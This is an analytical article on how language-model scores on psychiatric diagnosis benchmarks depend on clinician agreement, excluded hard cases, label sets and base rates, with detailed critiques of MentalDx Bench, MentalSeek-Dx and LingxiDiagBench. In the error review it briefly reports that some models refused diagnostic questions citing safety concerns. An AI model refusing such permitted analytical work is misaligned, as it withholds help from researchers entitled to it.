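| K-SADS-PL, Greek version | Structured interview | Major depressive disorder | 0.84 |
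| K-SADS-PL, Greek version | Structured interview | Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.73 |
| Parent interview, preschool children | Semi-structured interview | ADHD, combined type | 0.44 |
| Parent interview, preschool children | Semi-structured interview | Oppositional defiant disorder | 0.52 |

Structured questions generally improve agreement. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a meta-analysis in which kappa for versions of the SCID ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 between raters. For repeated interviews, it gives a typical range of 0.56 to 0.78. The Greek figures come from only 18 cases of depression and 9 of generalised anxiety disorder. The last two rows, from *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders*, show that following the DSM-5 criteria does not guarantee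 good agreement.

### How disagreement limits a score

Suppose clinician A diagnoses major depressive disorder in 200 of 1,000 patients, and a benchmark uses these diagnoses as reference labels. Clinician B interviews the same patients on another day and also diagnoses the disorder in 200 of them, with a kappa of 0.28 between the two clinicians.

If clinicians A and B each diagnose depression in 200 of 1,000 patients, they would agree on 68% of patients by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A kappa of 0.28 means they achieve 28% of the remaining 32 points, so they agree on 77%. B confirms only 85 of A's 200 diagnoses. If A's diagnoses were the benchmark labels, B's accuracy would be 77%, lower than the 80% for always answering "no depression".

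Now suppose a model always knows whether the patient really has the disorder. It would still lose marks wherever A was wrong. If A and B are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, the kappa between the model and A is the square root of the kappa between the two clinicians, or 0.53. B's score suffers from both clinicians' mistakes, and the model's only from A's. A kappa of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. Here are the same calculations for other values, with the base rate still at 20%:

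| Kappa between clinicians | Accuracy of a second clinician | Accuracy of a model that is always right about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 77% | 85% |
| 0.45 | 82% | 89% |
| 0.88 | 96% | 98% |

In the first row, a useless model and a perfect one score only five percentage points apart. A model that scored 95% on these labels would beat the perfect model's score only by reproducing A's mistakes, perhaps because it picked up A's reasoning from A's notes, or because it makes the same mistakes independently.

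The right kappa for this calculation depends on what the model reads. A chatbot that interviews patients itself is in the same position as clinician B, so the kappa for separate interviews applies. A model that reads A's notes has the information A chose to record, and the patient cannot give it a different account, so the kappas for a shared interview are a better guide and the limit is higher. This is one reason 72% exact matches on charts is compatible with a kappa of 0.28 in the field trials. The chart score also covers many diagnoses at once, so none of the percentages in the table applies to it directly.

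Researchers can raise the limit by having several clinicians judge each case and resolve their disagreements, as Lenz and colleagues did for symptom ratings. This reduces individual mistakes but not those that all the clinicians share.

### Agreement after the hard cases are gone

Some benchmarks report much better agreement than the DSM-5 trials, partly because they leave out the cases on which people disagree. Ernala and colleagues' psychiatrists sorted self-reports into "genuine", "noisy" and "maybe", with a kappa of 0.81. That figure covers only the choice between "genuine" and "noisy". An invented example with 100 accounts shows how much this can matter:

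| First psychiatrist | Second: genuine | Second: maybe | Second: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| Maybe | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Noisy | 3 | 7 | 30 |

The psychiatrists agree on 66 of the 100 accounts, and kappa is 0.47. Excluding the 34 accounts that at least one of them called "maybe" raises kappa to 0.82, with agreement on 60 of the remaining 66 accounts.

Jin and colleagues' figures show the same effect on a model's score. Qwen3's precision at finding disclosures was 88.0% on all the audited posts and 95.8% on those on which all three researchers agreed. Their kappa of 0.72 for symptoms and life events has a similar limit. It includes only cases in which both annotators thought the post mentioned the symptom or event, so it leaves out disagreements about whether the symptom or event was mentioned.

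When researchers drop unclear cases, their results apply only to the clearer ones, but psychiatrists on a ward have to treat both. Sun, Yu and colleagues began with 12,819 records and excluded 2,896, or 23%, because the records were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. If GPT-4.0 had matched the doctors' eventual diagnosis in half of those, its accuracy would have been 67% instead of 72%. Dropping unclear cases is still reasonable when researchers want labels they can trust, and some patients may have no correct diagnosis to score against.

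## Category and disorder accuracy on the same patient records

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the patients, the texts and the source of the labels all differ. MentalDx Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids this problem by labelling every record with both a category and a disorder. If a model does well on categories and badly on disorders, the reason cannot be that the patients were different.

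The benchmark has 712 de-identified hospital records. Each contains the main complaint, earlier illnesses, family history, a physical examination and a mental status examination, which is the clinician's description of the patient's appearance, speech, mood and thinking. Two psychiatrists labelled every record under ICD-11 with one of 16 categories and one of 76 disorders. Models choose from supplied options, so they do not have to recall names or codes. Sun and colleagues removed records that had several diagnoses or that they considered ambiguous, so the scores apply to the clearer cases. Their printed list has only 75 disorders and does not include panic disorder.

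### Three published scores and a fourth

N is the number of patient records. A model gets the category right in C of them, the disorder right in D, and both right in B.

- Category accuracy = C / N
- Disorder accuracy = D / N
- Joint accuracy = B / N
- Conditional accuracy = B / C, which is also joint accuracy divided by category accuracy

Sun and colleagues report the first three. Conditional accuracy can be calculated from them, and it measures how often a model picks the right disorder once it has picked the right category. For example, Qwen3-Max chose the right category for 592 records and got both labels right for 371 of those, so its conditional accuracy is 371 / 592, or 63%.

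| Model | Released | Category | Disorder | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 83.15% | 52.67% | 52.11% | 63% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 81.18% | 54.49% | 53.79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 80.76% | 59.69% | 58.15% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 78.37% | 55.20% | 54.49% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 47.47% | 14.75% | 10.96% | 23% |

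Among the general models, Qwen3-Max ranks first on category accuracy and fourth on disorder accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks third on category and first on disorder. With 712 records, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points could easily be chance, and Qwen3-Max leads on category by only 2.4 points (17 records). Claude's lead on disorder is 7 points (50 records), which is less likely to be chance.

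The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, has a conditional accuracy of 23%. Someone who knew the right category for every record and picked at random from its disorders would also be right about 23% of the time, because some categories have only one or two disorders. The comparison is rough, since the model found the right category for only 338 records and these may not be typical. Still, the model shows little ability to tell related disorders apart.

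### Chance and mismatched pairs

A gap between the two levels is partly to be expected, because guessing among 16 options succeeds more often than guessing among 76. The same correction for chance as in kappa gives:

- Qwen3-Max, category: (0.8315 − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16) = 0.82
- Qwen3-Max, disorder: (0.5267 − 1/76) / (1 − 1/76) = 0.52
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, category: 0.79
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, disorder: 0.59

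The gap between category and disorder accuracy remains almost unchanged, at 30 points for Qwen3-Max and 20 for Claude. Random guessing would be right too rarely at either level to explain the gap.

Disorder accuracy is slightly higher than joint accuracy for nearly every model, which should be impossible if the model respected the manual, since the disorder determines the category. The difference counts records in which the model named the right disorder and paired it with the wrong category:

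| Model | Both right | Only category right | Only disorder right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 371 | 221 | 4 | 116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 414 | 161 | 11 | 126 |
| GPT-5.1 | 383 | 195 | 5 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 260 | 27 | 347 |

The strong models rarely pair a correct disorder with the wrong category, but Qwen2.5-7B does so for 27 of its 105 correct disorders. One plausible source is the change from ICD-10 to ICD-11. ICD-10 placed hypochondriasis with the somatoform disorders, which involve physical complaints, whereas ICD-11 places it with obsessive-compulsive disorders. A model that learned the older arrangement could name the disorder correctly but put it in the wrong category.

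### Results by category

Sun and colleagues also report each model's accuracy separately for the 16 categories. These figures are disorder accuracies, since their average, weighted by the number of records in each category, matches the overall disorder score. The number of records can be inferred from the steps between percentages. For example, scores for personality disorders are all multiples of 7.69%, or one in 13. The inferred counts add up to exactly 712.

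The last column is for MentalSeek-Dx, a model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task.

| Category | Disorders listed | Records | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MentalSeek-Dx 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 7 | 97 | 33% | 40% | 58% |
| Neurocognitive (such as dementia) | 8 | 87 | 48% | 49% | 67% |
| Substance use or addictive behaviours | 12 | 85 | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| Anxiety or fear-related | 6 | 72 | 50% | 89% | 85% |
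| Schizophrenia and other psychotic | 5 | 64 | 20% | 34% | 67% |
| Dissociative | 6 | 47 | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| Stress-related | 4 | 40 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Obsessive-compulsive | 6 | 40 | 83% | 88% | 85% |
| Neurodevelopmental | 6 | 37 | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Feeding or eating | 6 | 35 | 91% | 86% | 97% |
| Catatonia | 2 | 30 | 73% | 83% | 90% |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 2 | 23 | 87% | 96% | 91% |
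| Bodily distress | 1 | 20 | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Disruptive behaviour | 2 | 18 | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Personality | 1 | 13 | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Elimination (such as soiling) | 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mood, neurocognitive, substance use and psychotic disorders make up 47% of the records but 66% of Claude's mistakes. In several of the categories where Claude does well, a single striking behaviour identifies the disorder. For example, eating soil or paper distinguishes pica from the other eating disorders. Mood and psychotic disorders, however, share most of their symptoms and differ in their course.

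More than half of Claude's lead over Qwen3-Max comes from anxiety disorders, where Claude is right on 64 records and Qwen3-Max on 36. The gap would be much smaller at a hospital that saw few patients with these disorders.

Three categories have only one listed disorder, so a model that picks the right category has also picked the right disorder. Personality disorder is one of them, yet the general models score between 0% and 38% on it. If the models chose only from the list, they got the category wrong, probably by assigning these patients to a more conspicuous one such as mood or anxiety. Bodily distress disorder, in which people are excessively preoccupied with physical symptoms, is similar, and no model scores above 25% on it. A gap between category and disorder accuracy therefore does not mean that every error is a confusion between disorders in the same category.

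The smallest categories have too few records to support conclusions about particular models. The personality category has 13 records, so one patient changes a model's score by almost 8 percentage points. The perfect scores for elimination disorders are based on four patients, and a model that was right only half the time would get all four right about once in 16 tries.

On the 85 substance use records, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each get 40 right, and DeepSeek-R1 and both sizes of MentalSeek-Dx get 41. These models differ by up to 17 points overall, so their scores here are unlikely to be this close by chance. The reason may be that the options include "multiple specified", "other specified" and "unknown or unspecified" substances, and choosing among these depends on what the clinician managed to find out and on coding habits. If so, about half of these records are nearly impossible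 to answer from the text, and a model that reasons better would not score much higher.

### The review of 360 errors

To find out why models went wrong, Sun and colleagues reviewed 360 incorrect answers and sorted them by type:

- **Wrong inference (25%):** the model identified the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion.
- **Identification failure (22%):** the model listed possible diagnoses and the correct one was not among them.
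- **Symptom omission (21%):** the model left out important symptoms.
- **Typographical errors (7%)** that prevented a match with the correct label.
- **Refusals (4%)**, in which the model cited safety concerns.

The rest fell into smaller groups, such as answers with several diagnoses and no main one. The refusal percentage may be too high, because the paper also gives a count of 8 refusals, which would be 2%.

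Sun and colleagues conclude that most failures come from deep flaws in diagnostic logic and not from trivial slips. Their claim that most failures are not trivial is well supported, but it is less clear that most come from flawed logic. Leaving out a symptom is a failure of reading, and missing a candidate diagnosis altogether can reflect a gap in knowledge. Only wrong inference is plainly a failure to reason from the evidence to the diagnosis.

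The proportions also depend on how reviewers define the error types. In *PsychBench*, 64% of errors were misjudged symptoms, mainly psychotic symptoms and the depressive and manic symptoms of bipolar disorder. If a model misses a past manic episode and answers "recurrent depressive disorder", that is a symptom error under this scheme, but a reviewer using Sun and colleagues' scheme could call it an omission or a wrong inference.

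### How Sun and colleagues trained MentalSeek-Dx

Sun and colleagues call their explanation "paradigm misalignment". They say general models match patterns, for example by going straight from hallucinations to schizophrenia, while psychiatrists form several hypotheses and eliminate them one by one. The team built MentalSeek-Dx to reason as psychiatrists do, starting from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

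The training data came from 15,000 cases at a medical centre, none of them in the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 first chose a category for each case using written definitions, then a disorder using that category's diagnostic criteria. It then rewrote the case to fit the chosen disorder. Sun, ymyang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, call this use of language models "data cleaning", but the printed prompt includes instructions to remove symptoms that do not fit the disorder and generate any missing core criteria. MentalSeek-Dx was therefore trained on cases that all looked like textbook examples.

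Next, Sun and colleagues generated a chain of reasoning for each case in three steps: use the symptoms to narrow the diagnosis to a category, propose two or three disorders, and use the criteria to eliminate all but one. The prompt for the last step included the answer, so the model was justifying a diagnosis it had already been given. They then trained Qwen2.5 on these texts.

Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model at each step. The model received a full reward for the right category. It then received between a quarter and a full reward, depending on rank, if the right disorder was among its first four candidates, and a full reward for the right final diagnosis. The reward weights shifted during training from the category towards the disorder.

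| Qwen2.5-14B after each stage | Category | Disorder | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.7% | 29.9% | 40% |
| Training without the reasoning steps | 69.2% | 47.4% | 68% |
| Training with the reasoning steps | 83.7% | 64.5% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning added (MentalSeek-Dx) | 84.0% | 70.1% | 83% |

The finished model identifies the correct category in 598 records, only 6 more than Qwen3-Max, but the correct disorder in 499, which is 124 more than Qwen3-Max and 74 more than Claude. Almost all of its advantage over the best general models comes from choosing the right disorder within the category. Its largest gains over Claude are on psychotic disorders (21 records), mood disorders (17) and neurocognitive disorders (15).

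These gains are the best evidence for the authors' explanation, but the results from each stage of training complicate it. If models fail to separate related disorders because they do not reason by elimination, the reasoning steps should have raised conditional accuracy the most. They raised it by 9 points, after ordinary training without them had already raised it by 28. They raised category accuracy more, by 14.5 points, although choosing the category was supposed to be easier. This comparison slightly understates the steps' effect on conditional accuracy, because a model that gets the category right more often also has to choose disorders for harder records. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the steps added 17 points to conditional accuracy and ordinary training added 36.

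The text of the steps also includes the definitions and criteria that Sun and colleagues had compiled with psychiatrists, so a model trained on the steps learns the criteria as well as how to go through them. Giving Claude the same criteria and asking it to follow the same three steps would separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the method, as would training a model on the criteria alone.

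Twelve medical experts also rated the reasoning of four models without knowing which model had written it. MentalSeek-Dx scored highest on all four scales, including how well it dealt with alternative diagnoses. The ratings are a useful check on readability and thoroughness, but Sun and colleagues had trained MentalSeek-Dx to write in exactly the form the experts were scoring.

### Two records that do not settle the question

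The appendix reproduces two records in full, and both raise doubts about whether the correct answer can be worked out from the text.

The first record describes a 39-year-old woman whose mood and sleep have been poor for six days. She sleeps about five hours a night and has no hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. This is her fourth admission, and several relatives have had depression or bipolar disorder. The reference label is recurrent depressive disorder. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned that she had a single depressive episode, and HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, diagnosed bipolar type II disorder.

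Sun and colleagues say that gpt-oss-120b overlooked a patient's repeated admissions for depression. The record mentions the admissions but gives no reason for them. It also describes only two symptoms over six days, while ICD-11 requires five symptoms over two weeks for a depressive episode. The label is probably right, because the psychiatrists who treated her would have known why she had been admitted before. A model that sees only this text has to guess, and if it applied the criteria strictly, it would not diagnose a depressive episode.

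In the second record, a 31-year-old woman has heard voices and had paranoid beliefs for about two weeks and has begun to improve on olanzapine, an antipsychotic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed schizophrenia, and MentalSeek-Dx diagnosed acute and transient psychotic disorder. Sun and colleagues present Claude's answer as an error caused by pattern matching, but the reference label printed with the record is schizophrenia, which would make Claude right and MentalSeek-Dx wrong.

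MentalSeek-Dx's diagnosis is better supported, since the criteria in Sun and colleagues' own prompt require schizophrenic symptoms to last at least a month, and this patient's had lasted two weeks. Either the printed label is a mistake or the reference label breaks the benchmark's own rule. Claude did consider alternatives, although the paper suggests it skipped them. It listed five, including the diagnosis that MentalSeek-Dx chose, and gave a reason against each. Its reason for rejecting that diagnosis was poor, because it called the two-week symptoms persistent. Ruling out a diagnosis for a poor reason calls for a different remedy than failing to consider alternatives.

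Two examples are weak evidence about 710 other records, but Sun and colleagues chose them to illustrate how models fail, and in both the label is hard to derive from the text. Parts of the text are probably a template, since both records list the same temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure.

### How much of the gap would psychiatrists show?

If related disorders are simply hard to tell apart, psychiatrists should also agree less on disorders than on categories. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, provide a way to check. Two psychiatrists independently read 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and gave ICD-10 codes, working only from the text that the models would see. Where both thought a note contained enough information, they agreed as follows:

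| Level | Example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad group | F30–F39, mood disorders | 89.5% |
| Three-character code | F33, recurrent depressive disorder | 81.0% |
| Full code | F33.1, current episode moderate | 79.9% |

The psychiatrists' agreement drops by 8.5 points from the group to the disorder. On MentalDx Bench, the drop is 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 for Qwen3-Max. When the psychiatrists agreed on the group, they also agreed on the disorder 91% of the time (81.0 / 89.5). The corresponding figure for Claude is 72%.

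If 9% of disorders are unavoidably disputed even after the category is settled, those disputes would account for about 55 of the 161 records (roughly a third) in which Claude had the right category but the wrong disorder, and for a quarter of Qwen3-Max's 221. These estimates are crude because the hospitals, manuals and patients all differ. The true share may also be lower, because the psychiatrists' disagreement includes mistakes by both readers. Even on these estimates, fine distinctions between disorders leave most of the gap between category and disorder accuracy unexplained.

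Agreement between psychiatrists varied widely by diagnosis. Of the notes that at least one psychiatrist gave the teacher's ICD-10 code, F33.1, both gave it in 92%. The figure was 69% for paranoid schizophrenia and 37% for unspecified acute and transient psychotic disorder. The lower agreement on psychotic disorders matches the low scores of Claude and Qwen3-Max on them, and suggests that the dispute over the 31-year-old's diagnosis is ordinary. The models also scored low on mood disorders, even though psychiatrists can evidently tell these apart when the notes are good enough.

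Presacan and colleagues found that models did worse on notes on which the psychiatrists disagreed, and that accuracy fell more for specific codes than for broad groups. Accuracy was around 75% for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and below 10% for two codes, F30 and F19. F30 is a manic episode in someone with no earlier mood episodes, so it differs from bipolar disorder only in the patient's history, and the notes record little history beyond whether the patient had been in a psychiatric hospital before. F19 covers the use of several drugs or of substances without their own code, much like the options that seem to limit every model on MentalDx Bench.

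### Weighing the explanations

Missing history cannot be the main cause of the errors on psychotic and mood disorders. From the same text, MentalSeek-Dx got 43 of 64 psychotic records right and Claude got 22, so those records must contain something that points to the label. It could be clinical evidence that Claude weighed badly, or a pattern in how these psychiatrists apply the criteria, which MentalSeek-Dx learned in training through the compiled definitions. For substance use and stress-related disorders, training on the criteria left MentalSeek-Dx level with Claude, so missing information or arbitrary coding is the better explanation.

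Some independent evidence suggests that reasoning matters. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning model Kimi-K2 get the category right on almost the same number of records (540 and 539), but gpt-oss-120b gets both labels right on 356 records and Kimi-K2 on 309. The small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b has a conditional accuracy of 59%, compared with 47% for Llama 3.1 70B and 42% for Qwen2.5-72B, which are several times larger. The models differ in other ways, including their training data, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

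However, general reasoning models close part of the gap without any psychiatric training, which counts against a strict version of the paper's claim. The most likely explanation is that general models identify the categories well but apply the criteria for individual disorders loosely, and that some of their errors come from records or labels that no reader could get right from the text.

### Newer models

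The newest models that Sun and colleagues tested date from late 2025. Later tests use different patients and lists of disorders, so they cannot directly show whether the gap has narrowed.

Presacan and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. However, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the most accurate at the three-character code level when the models received complete notes. Newer models therefore do not necessarily distinguish related disorders better.

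*DIPSY* (November 2026) tests more directly whether models rule out alternatives. In its simulated interviews, the model acting as doctor must list, after every reply, the disorders it still considers possible. The evaluators compute precision and recall by comparing this list with the disorders that the patient's answers so far allow. The table gives averages over 345 simulated patients across 23 disorders, played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

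| Model as doctor | Precision of candidates | Recall of candidates | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.66 | 0.62 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 41.4% |

The two weakest models dropped the most disorders they should have kept considering, which fits the idea that poor diagnosticians settle too early. The pattern disappears among the three strong models, where GPT-5.4 kept the most alternatives open but was slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet 5, which kept the fewest. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 widened from 2 points to 8 when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the patients. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, and the measure agrees only moderately with psychiatrists' ratings of the same lists (a correlation of 0.43).

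Claude Sonnet 5's 76% does not show an improvement over the 60% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached on MentalDx Bench, because the tests differ. The new test has 23 disorders instead of 76, and each simulated patient has a hidden profile built from the DSM criteria for one of them. A model that asks the right questions can therefore always get the information needed for the diagnosis, whereas the 39-year-old woman's record did not contain all of it.

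## How the number of options and the base rate change a score

A random guess is right more often with 23 disorders to choose from than with 76, so scores from tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare. A score also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that carry each label. If most patients in a test have depression, a system can score well by answering "depression" every time.

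### Chance level, majority baseline and lift

The chance level is the accuracy of picking at random among the options, which is 50% with two labels and about 8% with twelve. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The two are equal only if every label is equally common, which is rare in psychiatric data.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in a test have bipolar disorder, and the only answers are yes and no. The chance level is 50%, and the majority baseline, which answers "no" for everyone, is 95% accurate. A model with 90% accuracy scores far above chance but makes twice as many errors as the majority baseline.

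Lift is the difference between a model's accuracy and a baseline. A model that starts from a baseline of 95% can gain at most 5 points, so it helps to express lift as a share of the possible gain. The formula is the earlier correction for chance on MentalDx Bench, with any baseline in place of the chance level:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The result is 0 for a model that matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than the baseline.

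Fewer labels don't guarantee a higher score. On MentalDx Bench, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-Max choose from 16 categories, and it was right 83% of the time, although the most common category covers only 14% of the records. On a yes-or-no test in which 85% of people are healthy, a model would score higher than 83% by always answering "healthy". The number of options also doesn't show how similar they are. The 23 disorders in *MentalBench*, for example, include three presentations of ADHD that a model has to tell apart.

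### Three tasks on simulated consultations

In *LingxiDiagBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese psychiatric consultations in tasks with 2, 4 and 12 possible labels. They started from 1,709 real outpatient cases at the Shanghai Mental Health Center and generated 16,000 artificial patient records with a similar mix of ages and diagnoses. Language models then wrote a consultation for each record.

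The three tasks differ in which patients they include as well as in the number of labels:

- **2 labels:** depression or anxiety. Only patients with one of the two and no second diagnosis take part.
- **4 labels:** depression, anxiety, mixed, or other. Patients with both conditions and patients with other disorders, such as schizophrenia, now take part too.
- **12 labels:** ten ICD-10 codes, such as F32 (depressive episode) and F41 (other anxiety disorders), plus counselling and "others". A model may give one code or two.

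Xu and colleagues ran each task on 1,000 fixed transcripts. They also ran a live version in which the tested model interviewed a patient played by Qwen3-32B and then made a diagnosis. The headline results, 92.3%, 43.0% and 28.5%, are the best scores from the live version. In the abstract, Xu and colleagues describe the 43.0% as recognition of depression with anxiety, but it is the accuracy over all four groups.

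The steps between the published percentages show how many patients took part. The scores for 4 and 12 labels all move in steps of 0.5 points, which implies 200 patients. Most of the 2-label scores fit 52 patients, and the F1 values fit only if 40 of them had depression and 12 had anxiety. The 52 are probably the patients among the 200 who had only one of the two conditions. If so, we can work out rough baselines that the paper does not give:

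| Live consultations | 2 labels | 4 labels | 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 200 | 200 |
| Best model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 43.0% | 28.5% |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 1.3% |
| Majority baseline | 77% | at least 37% | at least 20% |
| Share of possible gain over the majority baseline | 67% | at most 10% | at most 11% |

The 4-label baseline comes from the 148 patients who were "mixed" or "other". At least 74 of them were in the larger group, so always naming that group would be right for at least 37% of the 200 patients. The table's 12-label figures are based on the assumption that a model must give exactly the right set of codes. This gives 78 possible answers (12 single codes and 66 pairs), and always answering "F32" would be right for the 40 patients with only depression.

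A score of 28.5% with 78 possible answers is strong compared with chance, at about 22 times the chance level, but compared with the majority baseline it is about as weak as the 4-label result. The majority baseline is the fairer comparison because anyone who knew anything about the clinic would guess depression more often than schizophrenia.

DeepSeek's 92.3% shows some skill, but it comes from 48 correct answers out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 97%. It is also the best score from 13 models under four interviewing methods, which makes a lucky result more likely. On the 1,000 fixed transcripts, the best 2-label score was 85.4%, against a majority baseline of about 71%, inferred from the published F1 values. The project's summary on Hugging Face, *LingxiDiagBench* (2026), calls the 2-label task "largely solved", a stronger claim than either result supports. In one live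 run, Qwen3-8B scored 78.8% while recognising only 2 of the 12 patients with anxiety.

### Whether a model must give every code

Xu and colleagues report several scores for the 12-label task but don't define plain accuracy, the measure behind the 28.5%. Plain accuracy almost certainly counts an answer as correct only if it matches the patient's full set of codes. On the fixed transcripts, Qwen3-8B's first code was right for 45.9% of patients, but its plain accuracy was 1.2%. That gap makes sense only if the model usually added a wrong code or left out a right one.

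F32 makes up 34.8% of the diagnoses in the synthetic data. Grok's accuracy on the first code alone was 37.5%, less than 3 points above that share. This is a fairer comparison than the 28.5% score under the full-set rule, because always answering "F32" would be wrong under that rule whenever a patient had a second code.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because the 200 live patients may have a different mix of diagnoses from the whole dataset. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got the first code right for 46% of patients on the fixed transcripts and for 20.5% to 27% in the live version. Poor interviewing or a sample with fewer cases of F32 could explain the drop.

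The scoring rule also affects the comparison between real and synthetic patients. Xu and colleagues repeated the live test with real records and got 12-label scores of up to 47.0%. They suggest the scores were higher because real cases show more typical symptoms. But plain accuracy is identical to first-code accuracy in all 25 runs on real records, so the scoring there probably counted only one code. If so, the comparable score for synthetic patients is 37.5%, not 28.5%, which cuts the apparent difference by about half.

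In a similar case from the Hugging Face summary, Qwen3-8B's 12-label accuracy on real transcripts rose from 4.1% to 41.4% after further training on the synthetic data. The summary treats this as a sign that the synthetic data carry clinical knowledge. But the model's first code was already right for 51.2% of those patients before the training, so much of the gain could come from learning how many codes to list.

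### More options or more difficult patients?

With the same interviewing method, Grok's accuracy fell from 88.5% with 2 labels to 43.0% with 4. The 4-label task adds both options and patients, so either or both could have caused the fall.

Patients with mixed or other conditions, whom the 2-label task leaves out, account for more than half of Grok's errors. Grok made 114 errors on the 200 patients. Only 52 of those patients were in the 2-label task, so at least 62 of the errors involve patients it leaves out. If Grok still correctly diagnosed the 46 patients it got right with 2 labels, it was right about only 40 of the other 148.

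The 4-label and 12-label tasks use the same patients. Grok's first code was correct for 37.5% of them in the 12-label task, only 5.5 points below its 4-label score. Its score fell another 9 points when the full set of codes had to be correct. The 5.5-point drop probably understates the effect of adding options, because a model that names only depression in a patient with both conditions is wrong in the 4-label task but can get credit for its first code in the 12-label task.

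On real records, this leniency reversed the expected order in 21 of the 25 live runs, with the model scoring higher on 12 labels than on 4. Qwen3-4B had the widest gap, with 46.5% on 12 labels and 26.0% on 4. The 4-label task was harder on these records because it required distinguishing patients with one condition from patients with both.

A cleaner experiment would first test the model on the same 52 patients with all four options available, then add the mixed patients and the others one group at a time. The first change in accuracy would show the effect of the extra options, and the later changes would show the effect of the extra patients.

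### What simple word counts achieve

Baselines that ignore the text are easy to beat if the text contains obvious clues, so Xu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on word frequencies. These classifiers only learn which words go with which label. The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 fixed transcripts.

| Method | 2 labels | 4 labels | 12 labels, full set | 12 labels, first code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
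| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 75.3% | 47.6% | 26.8% | 49.6% |
| Word frequencies, random forest | 75.1% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.1% | 47.0% | 35.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 80.3% | 43.4% | 40.9% | 48.7% |

All the LLMs in the study beat the word counts when there were 2 labels. None beat the random forest when there were 4 labels, or the logistic regression on the first of the 12-label codes.

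The classifiers had one advantage unrelated to psychiatry. Their training examples had the same base rates as the test, so they could learn how often this clinic's patients were labeled "mixed" or "other". The LLMs were given no examples and had to use base rates learned elsewhere. A psychiatrist new to a hospital would also need time to learn what was common there.

The synthetic text may also have helped the classifiers, since a language model that writes thousands of consultations tends to repeat itself. On real transcripts, the best LLM with 4 labels, Qwen3-32B, reached 52.4%, and the best word-count classifier reached 42.6%. Skill at reading patients' own words seems to matter more on real transcripts.

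### Two labels with four different base rates

The base rate can affect a score even when the number of options stays the same. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu and colleagues gave interviews with 555 adults to five LLMs from 2024 and 2025. They asked separate yes-or-no questions about whether each person had an anxiety disorder, depression, PTSD, or any current mental disorder. The reference labels came from separate SCID interviews by trained clinicians.

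The task was hard because the interviewers had asked people to describe the previous day, a very positive event, a very negative event, and times when they felt supported or rejected, but had not asked about symptoms. The anxiety label was also broad, covering generalised anxiety, social anxiety, panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

| Question | People with the condition | Majority baseline | Best model | Share of possible gain |
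|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 85.4% | 86% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 4% |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 77.5% | 81% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 16% |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 73.0% | 72% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | −4% |
| Any disorder | 51.7% | 51.7% | 65% (Llama 3 and GPT-5 Mini) | 28% |

The chance level is 50% in every row. The highest accuracy, 86% for depression, means about three more people classified correctly than by answering "no" for everyone, a difference that could easily be luck. The lowest accuracy, 65% for "any disorder", is the clearest evidence of skill. All five models beat the baseline for "any disorder", three did for PTSD, one did for depression and none did for anxiety.

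Zhu and colleagues also report low Matthews correlations, from 0.16 to 0.38 across models and questions. Given its 86% accuracy on depression and a correlation of at most 0.38, GPT-4.1 Mini must have missed at least 47 of the 81 people with depression. By the same calculation, it missed at least 73 of the 125 people with PTSD.

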